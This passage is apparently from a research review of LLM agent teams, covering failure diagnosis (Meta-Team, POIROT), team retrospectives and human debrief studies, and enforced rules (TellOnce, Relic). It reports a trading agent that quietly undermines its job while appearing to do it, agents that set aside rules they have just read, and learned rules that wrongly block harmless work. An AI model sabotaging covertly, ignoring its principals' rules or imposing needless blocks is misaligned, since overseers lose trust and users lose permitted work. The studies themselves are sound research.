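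This comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing, because the exchange scheme also gave each analyst a second look at its material and used a different rule for reaching a verdict. The analysts read records of work that other agents had done, and 44 of the 220 records involved no team, only the planning and tool-using parts of one coding agent. Hao and colleagues averaged three runs, but their significance tests cover Meta-Team's later task scores, not these accuracies. The exchange scheme also led to the best later scores. On one set of coding tasks, the team scored 53.9% after learning through exchange, 49.8% with one reader, 44.5% with separate readers, and 40.8% with no learning.

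### When sharing made the verdict worse

A month after Meta-Team, *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a procedure in which a team's agents diagnose its failures themselves. The researchers added its stages one at a time. At first, each agent read its own log of the session and voted privately. Then each agent also wrote an assessment of its own conduct and anything suspicious in the others' before voting. Next, the agents read a summary of everyone's assessments before they voted. In the full version, they could also question one another.

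Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested three models on three sets of failures. They took 121 cases from Who&When, and planted faults in RehabTeam, a simulated clinic for children's rehabilitation, and in TradingAgents, a simulated trading firm with twelve agents. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed as they added each stage. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change (p < 0.05).

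| Failures | Model | Adding self-assessment | Adding sharing | Adding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −4.1 | +2.5 | 0.0 |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | −4.1 | +1.7 | +4.1 |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | −0.8 | −3.3 | +4.1 |
| RehabTeam | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +31.3* | −5.3 | −16.0* |
| RehabTeam | GPT-OSS 120B | +6.0 | −2.0 | −15.3* |
| RehabTeam | GPT-OSS 20B | +1.3 | +1.3 | −13.3* |
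| TradingAgents | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +2.0 | −49.0* | +30.4* |
| TradingAgents | GPT-OSS 120B | +16.7* | −49.0* | +13.7* |
| TradingAgents | GPT-OSS 20B | +29.4* | −12.7* | −3.9 |
| Average | | +8.6 | −12.9 | +0.4 |

Self-assessment raised accuracy by 8.6 points on average, though only three of the nine gains and losses were significant. It mainly helped agents to be more selective about which culprits they named. Before writing an assessment, GPT-OSS 20B named an average of 7.6 of the 15 possible culprits in the trading firm, but afterwards it usually named one or none.

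The average loss of 12.9 points from sharing comes almost entirely from the trading firm. Across the other six rows, sharing lowered accuracy by less than one point on average, and none of those changes was significant. The trading records contained a decoy, a data feed that included company results from after the simulated date. It was unrelated to the planted faults, but it looked odd, and most agents mentioned it in their assessments. After reading the summary, many agents kept their original suspect and added the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that used the feed.

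This can reverse a verdict. Suppose eight of twelve agents accuse the real culprit and the other four accuse nobody, so the culprit is found by eight votes to none. If all twelve then also accuse the Fundamentals Analyst, the analyst is blamed instead, by twelve votes to eight, although no agent has withdrawn a correct accusation.

Questioning reduced the agreement between agents, but it did not restore the accuracy of independent votes. In the trading firm, the full procedure used about 80 to 110 times as many tokens as a single outside reader. Private votes after self-assessment used only 5 to 23 times as many, and were more accurate than the outside reader in all nine comparisons, significantly in eight. In the clinic, the outside reader almost never blamed the doctor, who acted first. With any model, it got at most 2 of 60 cases where the doctor was at fault exactly right, while the full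 procedure got 15. Both approaches nearly always missed a trading agent that appeared to do its job while quietly undermining it.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hao and colleagues found that exchange gave the best diagnoses, while Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that sharing did harm. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different cases. TraceElephant's records involve two to four agents and failures that arose naturally. The closest match in the POIROT study is Who&When, where sharing made no significant difference. The harm was large only in a twelve-agent firm with planted faults and a conspicuous decoy.

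The voting rules also differed. In Meta-Team's test, each analyst voted for one agent and one step, and well-supported dissent counted double. POIROT's agents could accuse several suspects at once, so they could agree with their colleagues without dropping their own suspects, and they did not have to name a step. POIROT's summary also listed every suspect that more than one agent had flagged, which pointed readers towards the popular choice. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest removing that list or asking for a single root cause, but have not tested either change. The two studies also used different models, and stronger models may be less likely to adopt a popular but wrong suspicion.

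The studies also seem to disagree about whether separate readers do better than one. In Meta-Team's test, separate readers did worse than a single reader on shorter records, but POIROT's independent voters beat a single reader even on the short Who&When logs. The results probably differ because each of Meta-Team's separate readers could only say whether its own agent was at fault, and the final answer came from the most confident reader. POIROT let agents blame one another and combined all their votes.

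POIROT gives the clearer evidence about sharing findings in a review, because only what the agents had read changed between their votes before and after sharing. Its agents wrote down their own views before seeing anyone else's, but in the trading firm this did not protect them from the other agents' influence. A team could also record each agent's single choice of culprit before circulating any findings, then require evidence from the record for a change of mind, though neither study tried this.

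## Team retrospectives

In a retrospective, a team reviews a finished project together to change how it does later ones. This includes tracing failures to their causes, but the team can also review a project that went well, discuss whether the team had the right members, and agree on new rules. People have held such reviews for decades, and researchers have measured how much they help.

### Debriefs in human teams

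The US Army calls team retrospectives after-action reviews, while medicine and aviation usually call them debriefs. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined 46 samples and found that debriefs raised performance by 0.67 standard deviations on average. A typical session took about 18 minutes. They translate the effect into a 25% improvement, which matches a gain in percentile rank rather than 25% more output. An average performer with debriefs would do about as well as someone at the 75th percentile without them.

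The effect falls to 0.54 without three unusually large results. It was 1.07 in studies that relied on people's ratings of performance and 0.58 in studies with objective measures. Many of the studies did not assign people to debriefs at random, which leaves some doubt about whether the debriefs caused the effect. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2020) found a larger average effect of 0.79 across 61 studies, though it counted a wider range of training outcomes.

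Tannenbaum and Cerasoli define a debrief as a review in which participants work out lessons for themselves, discuss particular events, and draw on more than one source of information. Its purpose must be to improve, not to judge anyone, because people who expect a rating to count against them become defensive and share less. Diaries and performance reviews don't meet this definition, so the effect sizes above aren't evidence that post-task reflection or performance reviews work.

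The two analyses only partly agree on what makes a debrief work. Both found that a debrief should match its goal, so a team that wants to work better together should discuss teamwork. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs about teamwork improved team performance by 1.20 standard deviations and individual performance by 0.41. Removing two outlier samples lowers the team figure to 0.55, so those samples account for most of the gap. Keiser and Arthur found that objective records of the performance helped consistently, but Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no benefit from aids such as video.

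The two meta-analyses differ most on who should lead a debrief. In the smaller one, debriefs with an impartial facilitator had an effect size of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without one, but only two samples lacked a facilitator. In Keiser and Arthur's larger one, team-led debriefs were among the most effective, provided they focused on the team.

Less is known about what happens after the meeting. *Fostering Effective Debriefs* connects debriefs with team reflexivity, the extent to which members openly discuss how they work in order to improve, and notes that research on debriefs has not explored how reflection leads to planning and action. Yin, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team reflexivity and team resources development, team resources utilization*, found at least moderate correlations between reflexivity and both performance and creativity, but this may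 be because good teams find it easier to talk about their work. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* describes research on lasting effects as "meager".

A person may understand a colleague's habits better after a debrief, even if nobody takes notes. But a retrospective among agents with fixed models can affect later work only if it changes some text, tool or role.

### OneManCompany's project retrospective

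For OneManCompany's retrospectives, Yu and colleagues specify that each agent's self-assessment should cover its main decisions, the obstacles it met and the solutions it adopted. The chief operating officer considers these self-assessments along with retry counts, supervisors' reasons for rejecting work and the resources used, then writes its feedback and standing rules.

In the case of the faulty checkout page, a team retrospective could reveal a cause that individual reflection might miss. The server engineer's self-assessment might mention switching prices from cents to dollars, and the front-end engineer's might mention dividing prices by 100. Each looks harmless alone, but a COO reading both could see why a $20 shirt cost 20 cents. The COO could then tell the server engineer to ask before changing an agreed interface, and require code reviewers to compare every change with that interface.

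This depends on the server engineer mentioning the switch. If the engineer considered the change routine and left it out, the COO might never find the cause, because the published procedure has the COO work from summaries and totals and does not mention reading the full record.

Yu and colleagues call the retry counts, rejection reasons and resource figures objective signals, but the rejection reasons are usually another agent's opinions. None of the three shows whether the client was satisfied. A sales report with the wrong comparison could pass review at the first attempt, cost very little, and still be useless to the client's board. The human chief executive can pass on a client's complaint, but the procedure does not require a result from outside the organisation before the agents assess themselves.

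The COO is also a poor match for the impartial facilitator in the debrief studies, because it may have divided up the project itself, as it did for the article about GitHub projects. If the way it divided the work caused the problem, it would have to identify its own mistake.

### Meta-Team's three levels

In Meta-Team, the system Hao and colleagues built around exchanges between agents, the agents hold a retrospective after every training task. Unlike the agents in OneManCompany, they learn the outcome of the task before they reflect. Every agent receives the team's final answer, the evaluator's verdict and a diagnosis of the error, and in the worked example they also receive the correct answer.

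In that example, a spreadsheet lists the books someone read in 2022, with start and finish dates, and the task is to find the one they read most slowly in words per day. The file agent worked out the reading days. The web agent looked up the word counts, but it found only estimates for some lesser-known books and did not label them as estimates. The planner treated every count as exact. The estimate for the right book, *Out of the Silent Planet*, was too high, so the team chose another.

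The retrospective then goes through three levels. At the first, each agent reviews its own record to identify what it did well, what went wrong, what was inefficient and what it would do differently. It can ask teammates how its work affected theirs, then save a new instruction or skill for itself. In the book example, the agents did not find the fault at this level alone because each agent's actions looked reasonable from its own record.

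At the second level, each pair of agents that exchanged messages rereads only those messages and discusses any problem. The planner could see from the correct answer that *Out of the Silent Planet* should have had the lowest number of words per day, so it questioned the word count. The web agent confirmed that the figure was an estimate, and the pair recorded a note about labelling such figures. Agents also keep profiles of one another, covering reliability, strengths, weaknesses and working style.

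The third level changes the team as a whole. All the agents can suggest improvements, and a chair, here the planner, decides which to adopt. The chair considers whether the team is the right size, whether anyone checked the important work, whether any agent was underused, and where the work stalled. It can add roles, remove them, or edit the team's constitution, a set of instructions that every member reads. After the book question, the chair added a rule that agents must label any figure from an outside source with its origin and their confidence in it, and recheck doubtful figures before using them in an important calculation.

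The rule is sensible and applies beyond that one question, but the planner found the problem by reasoning backwards from the correct answer. If the evaluator had reported only that the answer was wrong, the team would have had several possible explanations to sort through. If it had given no verdict, the agents might have recorded that their division of labour worked well.

### What Meta-Team's retrospectives achieved

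Hao and colleagues tested Meta-Team on six benchmarks, some of which they divided into subsets. For each benchmark or subset, the team practised on about 20 tasks and held retrospectives. The researchers then froze what the team had learned and tested the team on different tasks. They compared it with the same starting team without the learning phase and with a single agent. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the scores are averages of three runs.

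| Benchmark | Single agent | Team without learning | Team after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro: Ansible | 44.7 | 40.8 | 53.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro: qutebrowser | 62.7 | 61.0 | 66.2 |
| BeyondSWE: dependency migration | 43.5 | 37.6 | 45.6 |
| BeyondSWE: work across repositories | 41.7 | 40.4 | 43.3 |
| LoCoBench: new features | 64.5 | 57.6 | 67.1 |
| LoCoBench: restructuring code | 62.0 | 60.9 | 67.0 |
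| LOCA-Bench: office tools | 78.3 | 82.1 | 87.9 |
| GAIA: questions needing web research | 70.0 | 74.7 | 77.3 |
| ResearchRubrics: open-ended research | 43.9 | 49.5 | 55.8 |
| **Average** | **56.8** | **56.1** | **62.7** |

Learning improved the team's results by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The team did worse than a single agent on all six sets of programming tasks before learning, and better on all six afterwards. But the single agent had no learning phase, so the comparison does not show whether a team learns better than one agent given the same practice.

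Some of what the team learned carried over to somewhat different work. After practising on Python, it also beat the team that did no learning when both were tested on C, C++ and Java. On LOCA-Bench, it practised with one amount of background data and scored best at every other amount except the smallest. It added two workers during that practice, and Hao and colleagues credit this addition for its strong results with the largest amount.

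They also removed one level at a time on two sets of tasks.

| Version | Ansible | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| All three levels | 53.9 | 55.8 |
| Without the agent's own level | 48.5 | 47.9 |
| Without dealings between teammates | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| Without the whole-team level | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| No learning | 40.8 | 49.5 |

Learning at the level of the individual agent mattered most. Without it, the ResearchRubrics team scored 1.6 points lower than with no learning at all, so better rules for working together did not make up for what individual agents had not learned. Agents can consult their teammates at this level too, so the result is not evidence for reflecting alone.

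The evidence for the other two levels is weaker. Removing the whole-team level lowered the Ansible score by two points, which is equivalent to fewer than two of the 76 test tasks. The drop was larger on ResearchRubrics, but Hao and colleagues list the initial team there as a single agent, so some of the level's benefit may have come from adding members. The losses from removing each level separately do not add up to the total gain on either set, which suggests that the levels overlap or depend on one another.

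This is still the most direct evidence that a retrospective can help a team of agents, but it applies to a team that receives reliable verdicts, reviews about 20 similar tasks, and then stops changing. OneManCompany's retrospectives, by contrast, are supposed to continue indefinitely, on whatever projects come in, often without an outside verdict.

### Lessons that hurt on other kinds of work

What a company learns from writing articles may be wrong for building games. Cao, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EvoTeam* by training Meta-Team on one kind of task and then on another. It did worse on the second kind than a Meta-Team trained only on that kind, even when both kinds came from the same benchmark and the original team structure suited both.

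One failure came from a rule the team had learned while diagnosing problems in code. Under this rule, the file agent reported its findings to the planner, which then gave the final answer. This is a good way to finish a diagnosis, but on a task that required new code, it could end the work before anyone had written or tested the program.

Cao and colleagues then compared training a new team for each kind of task (separate training) with training one system on all 116 practice tasks in shuffled order (mixed training). Every system used GPT-5.6-Luna. The table shows average scores over six sets of test tasks.

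| System | Separate training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-Team | 58.30 | 55.55 |
| EvoTeam | 58.85 | 59.58 |

A team with no learning scored 52.08. Meta-Team gained 6.2 points with separate training, close to the 6.6 its creators reported with a different model, which makes the original result more believable.

Mixed training lowered Meta-Team's average score by 2.75 points, with nearly all of the drop on two benchmarks. Its score on GAIA fell from 73 to 67, below the 72 of the team with no learning. On LOCA-Bench it fell from 69.58 to 58.33, which was still well above the team with no learning. The programming scores barely moved or rose slightly. Mixed training used the same practice tasks, so a shortage of relevant experience cannot explain the drop. The mixed systems started from a shared pool of agents instead of a team designed for each benchmark, which may explain part of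 the drop.

EvoTeam deals with the problem by limiting where each lesson applies. It keeps a library of teams, each with a list of possible members and a description of the work it suits. For a new task, it chooses a team from the library or creates one. Rules about handing over work stay with the team that learned them, while agents keep their own skills when they join other teams. For example, a software team doesn't have to adopt a rule for ending a diagnosis, but the file agent can still use what it learned about reading files.

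EvoTeam was only about half a point ahead of Meta-Team with separate training, but four points ahead with mixed training. When Cao and colleagues removed the rules but kept the library of teams, the score fell by 10 points on GAIA and 8.75 on LOCA-Bench, though it rose slightly on one of the programming sets.

Lessons learned by a team using one model also helped a team using another. On GAIA, a team using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 58 with no learning, 80 with lessons it had learned itself, and 76 with lessons learned by a team using GPT-5.6-Luna. A company that replaces agents or upgrades their models could therefore keep using its existing lessons.

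OneManCompany sends its standing rules to the "relevant agents" in later projects, which may not be narrow enough. The same engineer could diagnose a fault in one project and write new software in the next, where a rule from the first project could be wrong. Each rule should also name the kind of project it is for.

### Who may propose and decide

In Meta-Team, the chair decides which changes to adopt. Hwang, Choi and Lee (2026), in *Evolve Together, Fall into Place*, tested other ways of deciding. Their framework, AGORA, keeps Meta-Team's three levels but has four arrangements, which vary in what agents share, who may propose changes to the team, and who decides.

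| Arrangement | What agents share about one another | Who proposes team changes | How the team decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Any agent | Adopts every proposal |
| Collaboration | Detailed notes, which teammates review | Any agent | Counts reviews for and against |
| Conformity | Notes that defer to each agent's view of itself | The chair | The chair decides alone |
| Competition | Brief notes, alongside scores comparing their contributions | The chair | The chair decides after seeing teammates' reviews |

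Under competition, the highest-scoring agent becomes chair for the next round, unless there is a tie. The chair stays the same in the other three arrangements. In all four, a separate test can reverse a team change that clearly does harm.

Hwang and colleagues tried each arrangement with three kinds of team. One used a weaker model for every role, and another used a stronger one throughout. The mixed team used the stronger model only for the role that limited the team's results, such as the web agent on GAIA, and kept the weaker model for the chair. They also tried three methods of individual learning: Meta-Team's self-reflection; SkillOpt, which revises a written guide for each role using graded records; and MemRL, which stores past attempts and favours memories that led to success. Across three benchmarks, this gave 27 combinations for each arrangement.

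Without any social arrangement, learning rarely raised scores much. It added at most 4.3 points in 23 of the 27 combinations, and lowered the score in 11 of them. In 17 combinations, the team scored lower than a single strong agent that had learned by the same method. The table shows the scores for SkillOpt on two benchmarks.

| Benchmark and team | Before learning | None | Collaboration | Conformity | Competition |
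|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, all weak | 21.7 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 28.3 |
| GAIA, mixed | 48.3 | 51.7 | 62.5 | 50.8 | 74.2 |
| GAIA, all strong | 45.0 | 60.8 | 51.7 | 57.5 | 51.7 |
| LoCoBench, all weak | 52.9 | 48.5 | 54.9 | 45.8 | 28.3 |
| LoCoBench, mixed | 80.5 | 72.7 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 82.5 |
| LoCoBench, all strong | 63.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 83.8 |

The largest advantage over a strong agent that learned alone was on GAIA, where the mixed team under competition scored 74.2 against the single agent's 49.2. No arrangement was best for every team, and competition nearly halved the all-weak team's score on LoCoBench.

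Hwang and colleagues report that the best of three arrangements beat having none in 24 of the 27 combinations, but they chose the best one after seeing the test scores. If all four options were equally good and differed only by luck, the best of the three would still beat having none about three times in four, or in roughly 20 of the 27 combinations. The individual gains, particularly the largest ones, are better evidence than the count.

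Conformity is the closest of the four to Meta-Team's original rule, because the chair alone decides. With Meta-Team's learning method, it raised scores by an average of about 2.4 points across the nine combinations of team and benchmark. Hao and colleagues found a gain of 6.6 points, but AGORA used smaller models, different tasks and tighter limits on sharing, so its lower result is not a failed replication.

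### Why authority moved to the strongest member

The mixed GAIA team began with a weak planner as chair and a strong web agent doing the research. The planner relayed questions and answers, so the team made about 47 model calls per task, roughly twice as many as the web agent working alone, and scored slightly lower than that agent did. Under competition, the web agent earned the top score and became chair. It then did most tasks almost entirely by itself, without going through the planner, and used about 19 calls per task.

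Part of this shift was built into the rules, which make the top scorer chair. The experiment adds evidence that the success of this rule depends on the quality of the scores. With Meta-Team's learning method, the web agent also became chair and the team scored 63.3. With MemRL, the planner remained chair and the team scored only 50.8. On OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about documents, competition made a weak agent chair, and the mixed team scored 15.1, compared with 21.5 with no arrangement.

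Teammates still helped when they relieved a bottleneck. On LoCoBench, agents have to read large amounts of code within 15 minutes. Before any learning, the mixed team, whose weak readers shared that work, ran out of time on 5.4% of attempts, compared with 12.8% for the strong agent alone. When every member was strong, dividing the work mostly added waiting. Under conformity, the chair ruled that the planner should write the code itself, and removed the developer within two rounds. The score rose from 63.0 to 87.2, with only one agent still active.

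Two of the most successful teams in the study ended up hardly working as teams. Their retrospectives were valuable partly because the teams could conclude that a teammate was unnecessary. A company that allows retrospectives to lead only to new rules, and never to dropping a role or bypassing a manager, would miss these gains.

The web agent also beat the same model that had learned alone, so leaving the work to the best agent does not fully explain the team's results. Across 120 attempts at GAIA questions, the web agent succeeded on 35 that the solo agent failed, and failed on only 5 that the solo agent got right. Hwang and colleagues conclude that it had learned from its teammates. On GAIA, two of the four revisions to its guide passed a test of whether they improved results, compared with none of the solo agent's four. On LoCoBench, the team's planner and the solo agent each had two revisions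 accepted, but the planner still did better, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to a workflow the team had written into its constitution.

Luck may account for some of these differences, because each condition had only one learning run. The three test runs show how much a finished team's score varies, but not whether the same team would learn the same lessons if it started again. The time limit also affected scores, because an attempt that ran out of time counted as a failure. Several teams shared the same processors, so extra agents could slow one another down. In the all-strong LoCoBench team under conformity, the share of attempts that ran out of time fell by 18.8 points, from 23.2% to 4.4%, which could account for most of the 24.2-point rise in the score. Time limits explain much less of the GAIA result, where the mixed team had run out of time on only 7.5% of attempts before learning.

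Competition also conflicts with the advice to keep human debriefs free of judgement, because it shows agents how their contributions compare and gives the winner authority. It is unclear whether agents share less when they know the scores. Less sharing may hardly have mattered in the mixed GAIA team, because the gain depended on finding the strongest member and letting it work.

OneManCompany's retrospective resembles conformity in that one manager turns everyone's accounts into rules. On PRDBench, Yu and colleagues ran the founding side of the company on a lightweight Gemini model and recruited an engineer and an architect that run on Claude Code. This may have made the company similar to AGORA's mixed teams. AGORA's mixed team did well on LoCoBench from the start, but its weak chair held it back on GAIA. A company could find out which case applies by giving some projects directly to its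 strongest worker and comparing the results with the full team's.

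## Turning lessons into standing rules

At its retrospective on the faulty checkout page, the team might decide that code reviewers must compare every change with the agreed interface. The rule will help later projects only if reviewers follow it. A team can store such a lesson as text that agents read before they work, or as a check in the software that runs the team. The check would block a change from being merged into the shared code until the review record includes the comparison. OneManCompany stores its standing rules as text.

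### Reading a rule and following it

Agents often break rules they have just read. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from real cases in which users corrected coding agents. It has 19 tasks and 29 points to check, such as cleaning up files and following the user's preferred style. The table shows how often six models complied on average.

| What the agent received | Compliance |
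|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with checks during the work | 70.1% |

The agents often repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to carry it out, or set it aside to finish the task. The version with checks also defined more precisely when each rule applied, so the checks may not explain the whole gain.

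*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that each added rule takes some of the model's attention away from the others, and that only ordinary program code can guarantee that a step happens. In Zhou and colleagues' test, trimming the list to the relevant rules made almost no difference, but the full list had only 29 rules.

Written rules can be enough when agents mainly need to know what the team wants. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated a fully booked clinic in which each caller had a separate agent. Urgent patients often missed their deadlines because the agents offered them alternatives or later dates instead of moving a routine appointment. The researchers then told every agent not to pass urgent patients on, to act on what other callers said, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Claude Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8%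 with Claude Sonnet 5. A single agent handling every patient had achieved 84.3% with Opus and 74.2% with Sonnet.

Written guidance helped less when the agents shared a food order or a booking, because an agent often checked out before reading the others' messages. House rules against this improved the results, but the teams still did much worse than a single agent. Paliskara and colleagues then changed the software so that no agent could check out with unread messages, and reran episodes in which the team had ignored a user's request. With Opus 5, the team honoured the request in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the change. The written rules were tested differently, so these figures do not show how much better the software check worked than the rules.

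Checks don't always help. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested several checks on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found no significant effect. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checks can raise the success rate when they stop an action that would have made the task impossible to complete. A check probably adds little where agents rarely break the rule or can easily recover from breaking it.

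### The life of one rule in Relic

Relic, a system from September 2026, turns recurring problems into rules that software enforces. In *RELIC*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed one rule through a 336-step run in which eight agents built Mini Blobstore, a small data-storage program. The rule is much like the one for the checkout page.

First, an agent refused a pull request (a request to merge a change into the shared code) because it lacked tests. Other pull requests then repeatedly failed automated checks against the written specification. At step 12, an agent proposed a rule for any change to functions that other parts of the program call. The rule would block merging until the review record listed each changed function, matched it to the specification, and showed that the relevant tests had passed.

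To pass in Relic, a proposal needs two supporters, two approvers, at least three steps of review, and a score of 0.6 or more based on a language model's evaluation. The software can supply any approvals still missing after 24 steps, but it did not do so for this rule, which passed at step 21.

Adoption affected both what the agents chose to do and what the software let them do. In Relic, a scoring program picks each agent's next action, and the language model writes any code or messages that the action needs. The program gives every available action a score, u, based on 32 features, such as progress, fit with the agent's role, and the risk of breaking a rule. It can take the highest-scoring action or pick at random. Apart from a small random adjustment, the probability of picking action a is then

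P(a) = exp(u(a)/0.6) / Σ exp(u(b)/0.6)

where the sum covers every available action b. The basic weight on the risk of breaking a rule is −0.40. Raising that feature by 1 therefore multiplies the odds of an action, relative to any other, by exp(−0.40/0.6), or about 0.51. The software also refuses actions that fail a rule's check, whatever their score.

The software first blocked a merge under the new rule at step 26. Agents amended the rule at steps 33 and 59, through the same approval procedure, and never retired it. The software enforced the rule more often after each amendment, though this does not show that the new wording was better. By the end of the run, the software had enforced the rule 211 times on 12 pull requests, an average of nearly 18 times each.

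The team merged 76 pull requests, and its program passed 28 of 35 hidden tests. A similar team without rule-making merged four, and its program passed none. But this run was not typical. Across three runs with each of two models, Relic did 6.67 percentage points worse on the study's main measure for Mini Blobstore than the teams without rule-making.

### What rule-making added across 360 runs

The main study covered ten programs, three models, three random seeds and four conditions, for 360 runs in total. The agents wrote five programs from an empty skeleton and repaired or extended existing software for the other five. Du and colleagues grouped related hidden tests into contracts and counted a contract as complete only if the final shared code passed every test in it.

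| Condition | Complete contracts | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.22% | 3.4 million |
| Ordinary team of eight, whose language models choose actions | 15.97% | 45.2 million |
| Structured team of eight, with the scoring program and individual learning | 14.06% | 4.3 million |
| Relic: the structured team with rule-making | 19.76% | 7.3 million |

In the main comparison, the structured team did 5.71 percentage points better with rule-making than without it (95% interval 2.97 to 8.55). The interval reflects how much results varied between repeated runs on these ten programs, so the gain on other kinds of work could easily fall outside it. All three models improved, but GPT-5.6 Terra's own interval includes zero.

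Relic's lead over the ordinary team was smaller, at 3.79 points, because the structured team without rules did slightly worse than the ordinary one. But the ordinary team used about six times as many tokens as Relic.

Rule-making used about 3 million extra tokens per run, an increase of 70%, but the extra tokens do not seem to explain the gain. For two of the models, Du and colleagues also scored Relic at its last saved point before it had used more tokens than the matching team without rules. It led by 7.45 points there, compared with 6.51 at the end of the run.

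Agents could write reflections in all four conditions, but only Relic let a reflection lead to a proposal, an adopted rule, enforcement and later amendment. The 5.71-point gain in the main contrast measures the combined effect of these stages, so it does not isolate the effect of reflection meetings. Some of the gain may not come from lessons the agents learned. In all 60 Relic runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.6, the environment also supplied two rules, one on review before merging and one on recording experiments. The structured teams without rule-making recorded no use of such rules.

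### Text compared with enforcement

To measure what enforcement adds, Du and colleagues ran a version of Relic in which agents still proposed, approved and revised rules, but the software only displayed them as text. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with the same programs and seeds. Teams completed 15.03% of contracts with text rules and 22.20% with enforced rules, a difference of 7.18 points (95% interval 3.54 to 10.91). Structured teams using the same model without rule-making had completed 14.05%. Nearly all of the benefit of rule-making therefore depended on enforcement, which here includes the rules' effect on the scoring program as well as the blocked actions.

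A lasting company also needs rules that work for agents who join later. Du and colleagues tested this on new teams running GPT-5.6 Terra, which had none of the earlier agents' memories, messages or code. They condensed common rules from earlier runs into a fixed set of six. One requires an independent review before a merge, and another forbids agents to rerun a failed test when nothing has changed. Some teams received the six rules only as text, while others received the same text and had the rules enforced. Neither group could make new rules. The comparison teams, which inherited nothing, came from the main study.

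| Measure | No inherited rules | Rules as text | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tests passed | 25.4% | 34.6% | 41.2% |
| Complete contracts | 18.6% | 31.5% | 32.3% |

Comparing teams that had no inherited rules with teams given the rules only as text measures the effect of the rules' content. Teams whose rules were also enforced had the same wording but scored about 6.5 points higher on tests passed, so this gap measures the effect of enforcement. The 95% interval is 0.7 to 15.6 points, so the true effect could be small. On complete contracts, text alone did almost as well as enforcement.

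Rules given as text helped these new teams much more than they helped the Opus 4.6 teams that wrote their own. The models differed, and the researchers had also selected the six inherited rules and rewritten them so that software could check every condition. Precise wording may provide much of the benefit of enforcement, while the rules that agents write for themselves may be too loosely worded to work as text. Because of the rewriting, the experiment does not show how well new agents would do with an old team's rules in their original wording.

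Enforced rules may help an agent working alone as well. Du and colleagues gave a coding agent nine fixed rules, six of which the software enforced, and its average score on 25 programming tasks rose from 64.2% to 70.9%. The software refused only 40 actions, while the agent carried out 2,215. In 26 of those refusals, the agent had changed its code without retesting it.

### Why counting rules does not measure improvement

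Du and colleagues counted the rules that agents had proposed in the 60 Relic runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Stage | Rules |
|---|---|
| Proposed | 497 |
| Adopted at some point | 405 |
| Still adopted at the end | 393 |
| In sustained use | 280 |
| Linked to independently evaluated outcomes | 32 |

A rule counted as in sustained use if agents used it on at least two occasions, the last at least 48 steps after its adoption. The records also link each of the 32 rules in the bottom row to a change in the shared work and to the evaluator's results, but this link does not prove that the rule improved those results.

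A team's count of 405 adopted rules would mostly measure activity rather than progress. The teams with text-only rules adopted 227 in 30 runs and did hardly any better than teams with no rule-making. Agents used rules most often on Mini Blobstore, the only one of the ten programs on which Relic did worse than its control. In the run with the interface rule, the team adopted six other rules, at least five of which never blocked anything.

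More rules can also do harm. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Organizational Control Layer*, turned failures in simulated price negotiations into 26 candidate rules for a seller agent, but only three passed their tests. They then compared the agent's performance with no learned rules, with all 26, and with only the three that passed. A negotiation counted as a valid success if it ended in a deal with no violations or wrongly blocked steps.

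| Learned rules | Violations with hostile buyers | Harmless negotiations with a wrongly blocked step | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0% | 0.0% | 54.4% |
| All 26 | 28.9% | 13.3% | 46.7% |
| The three that passed | 31.1% | 0.0% | 57.8% |

The three rules prevented nearly as many violations as the full set of 26. The other 23 disrupted so many harmless negotiations that the seller did worse with the full set than with no learned rules. Valid success followed the same pattern when the seller ran on Claude instead of Qwen-plus.

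### Blocked work, outdated rules and repeal

The interface rule in the Mini Blobstore run delayed good work as well as bad. Of the 12 pull requests it blocked, 11 merged between 15 and 112 steps after first being blocked. The twelfth never merged, although a reviewer had approved it and the team had tested its latest version 87 times. The agents built a tool to help with the repair, but nobody overrode the rule.

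A check obstructs an agent less if it leaves the agent a way forward. Each of the six inherited rules blocks only a particular step, such as opening or merging a pull request, so the agent can keep editing the code until it complies. The rule on independent review has an exception for a team with only one member, which could otherwise never merge anything. Shi and colleagues compared two versions of their negotiation software in 50 negotiations. Neither let a violation through, but the version that only rejected forbidden offers reached a valid deal 60% of the time, while the version that replaced each rejected offer with a permitted one did so 94% of the time.

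Relic's agents retired only 12 of the 405 rules they adopted, perhaps because each run covered a single program and left little time for rules to go out of date. A company that takes on varied projects would probably need to retire more.

When Relic's agents reflect, the software shows them how much work each rule has recently held up and prompts them to consider whether any should be changed or removed. An agent that wants a rule changed has to write the replacement in full, because the software can't enforce a complaint that the rule is too strict. In one run, the agents adopted a rule requiring the team to review the benefits and drawbacks of any rule that blocked too many requests in a week.

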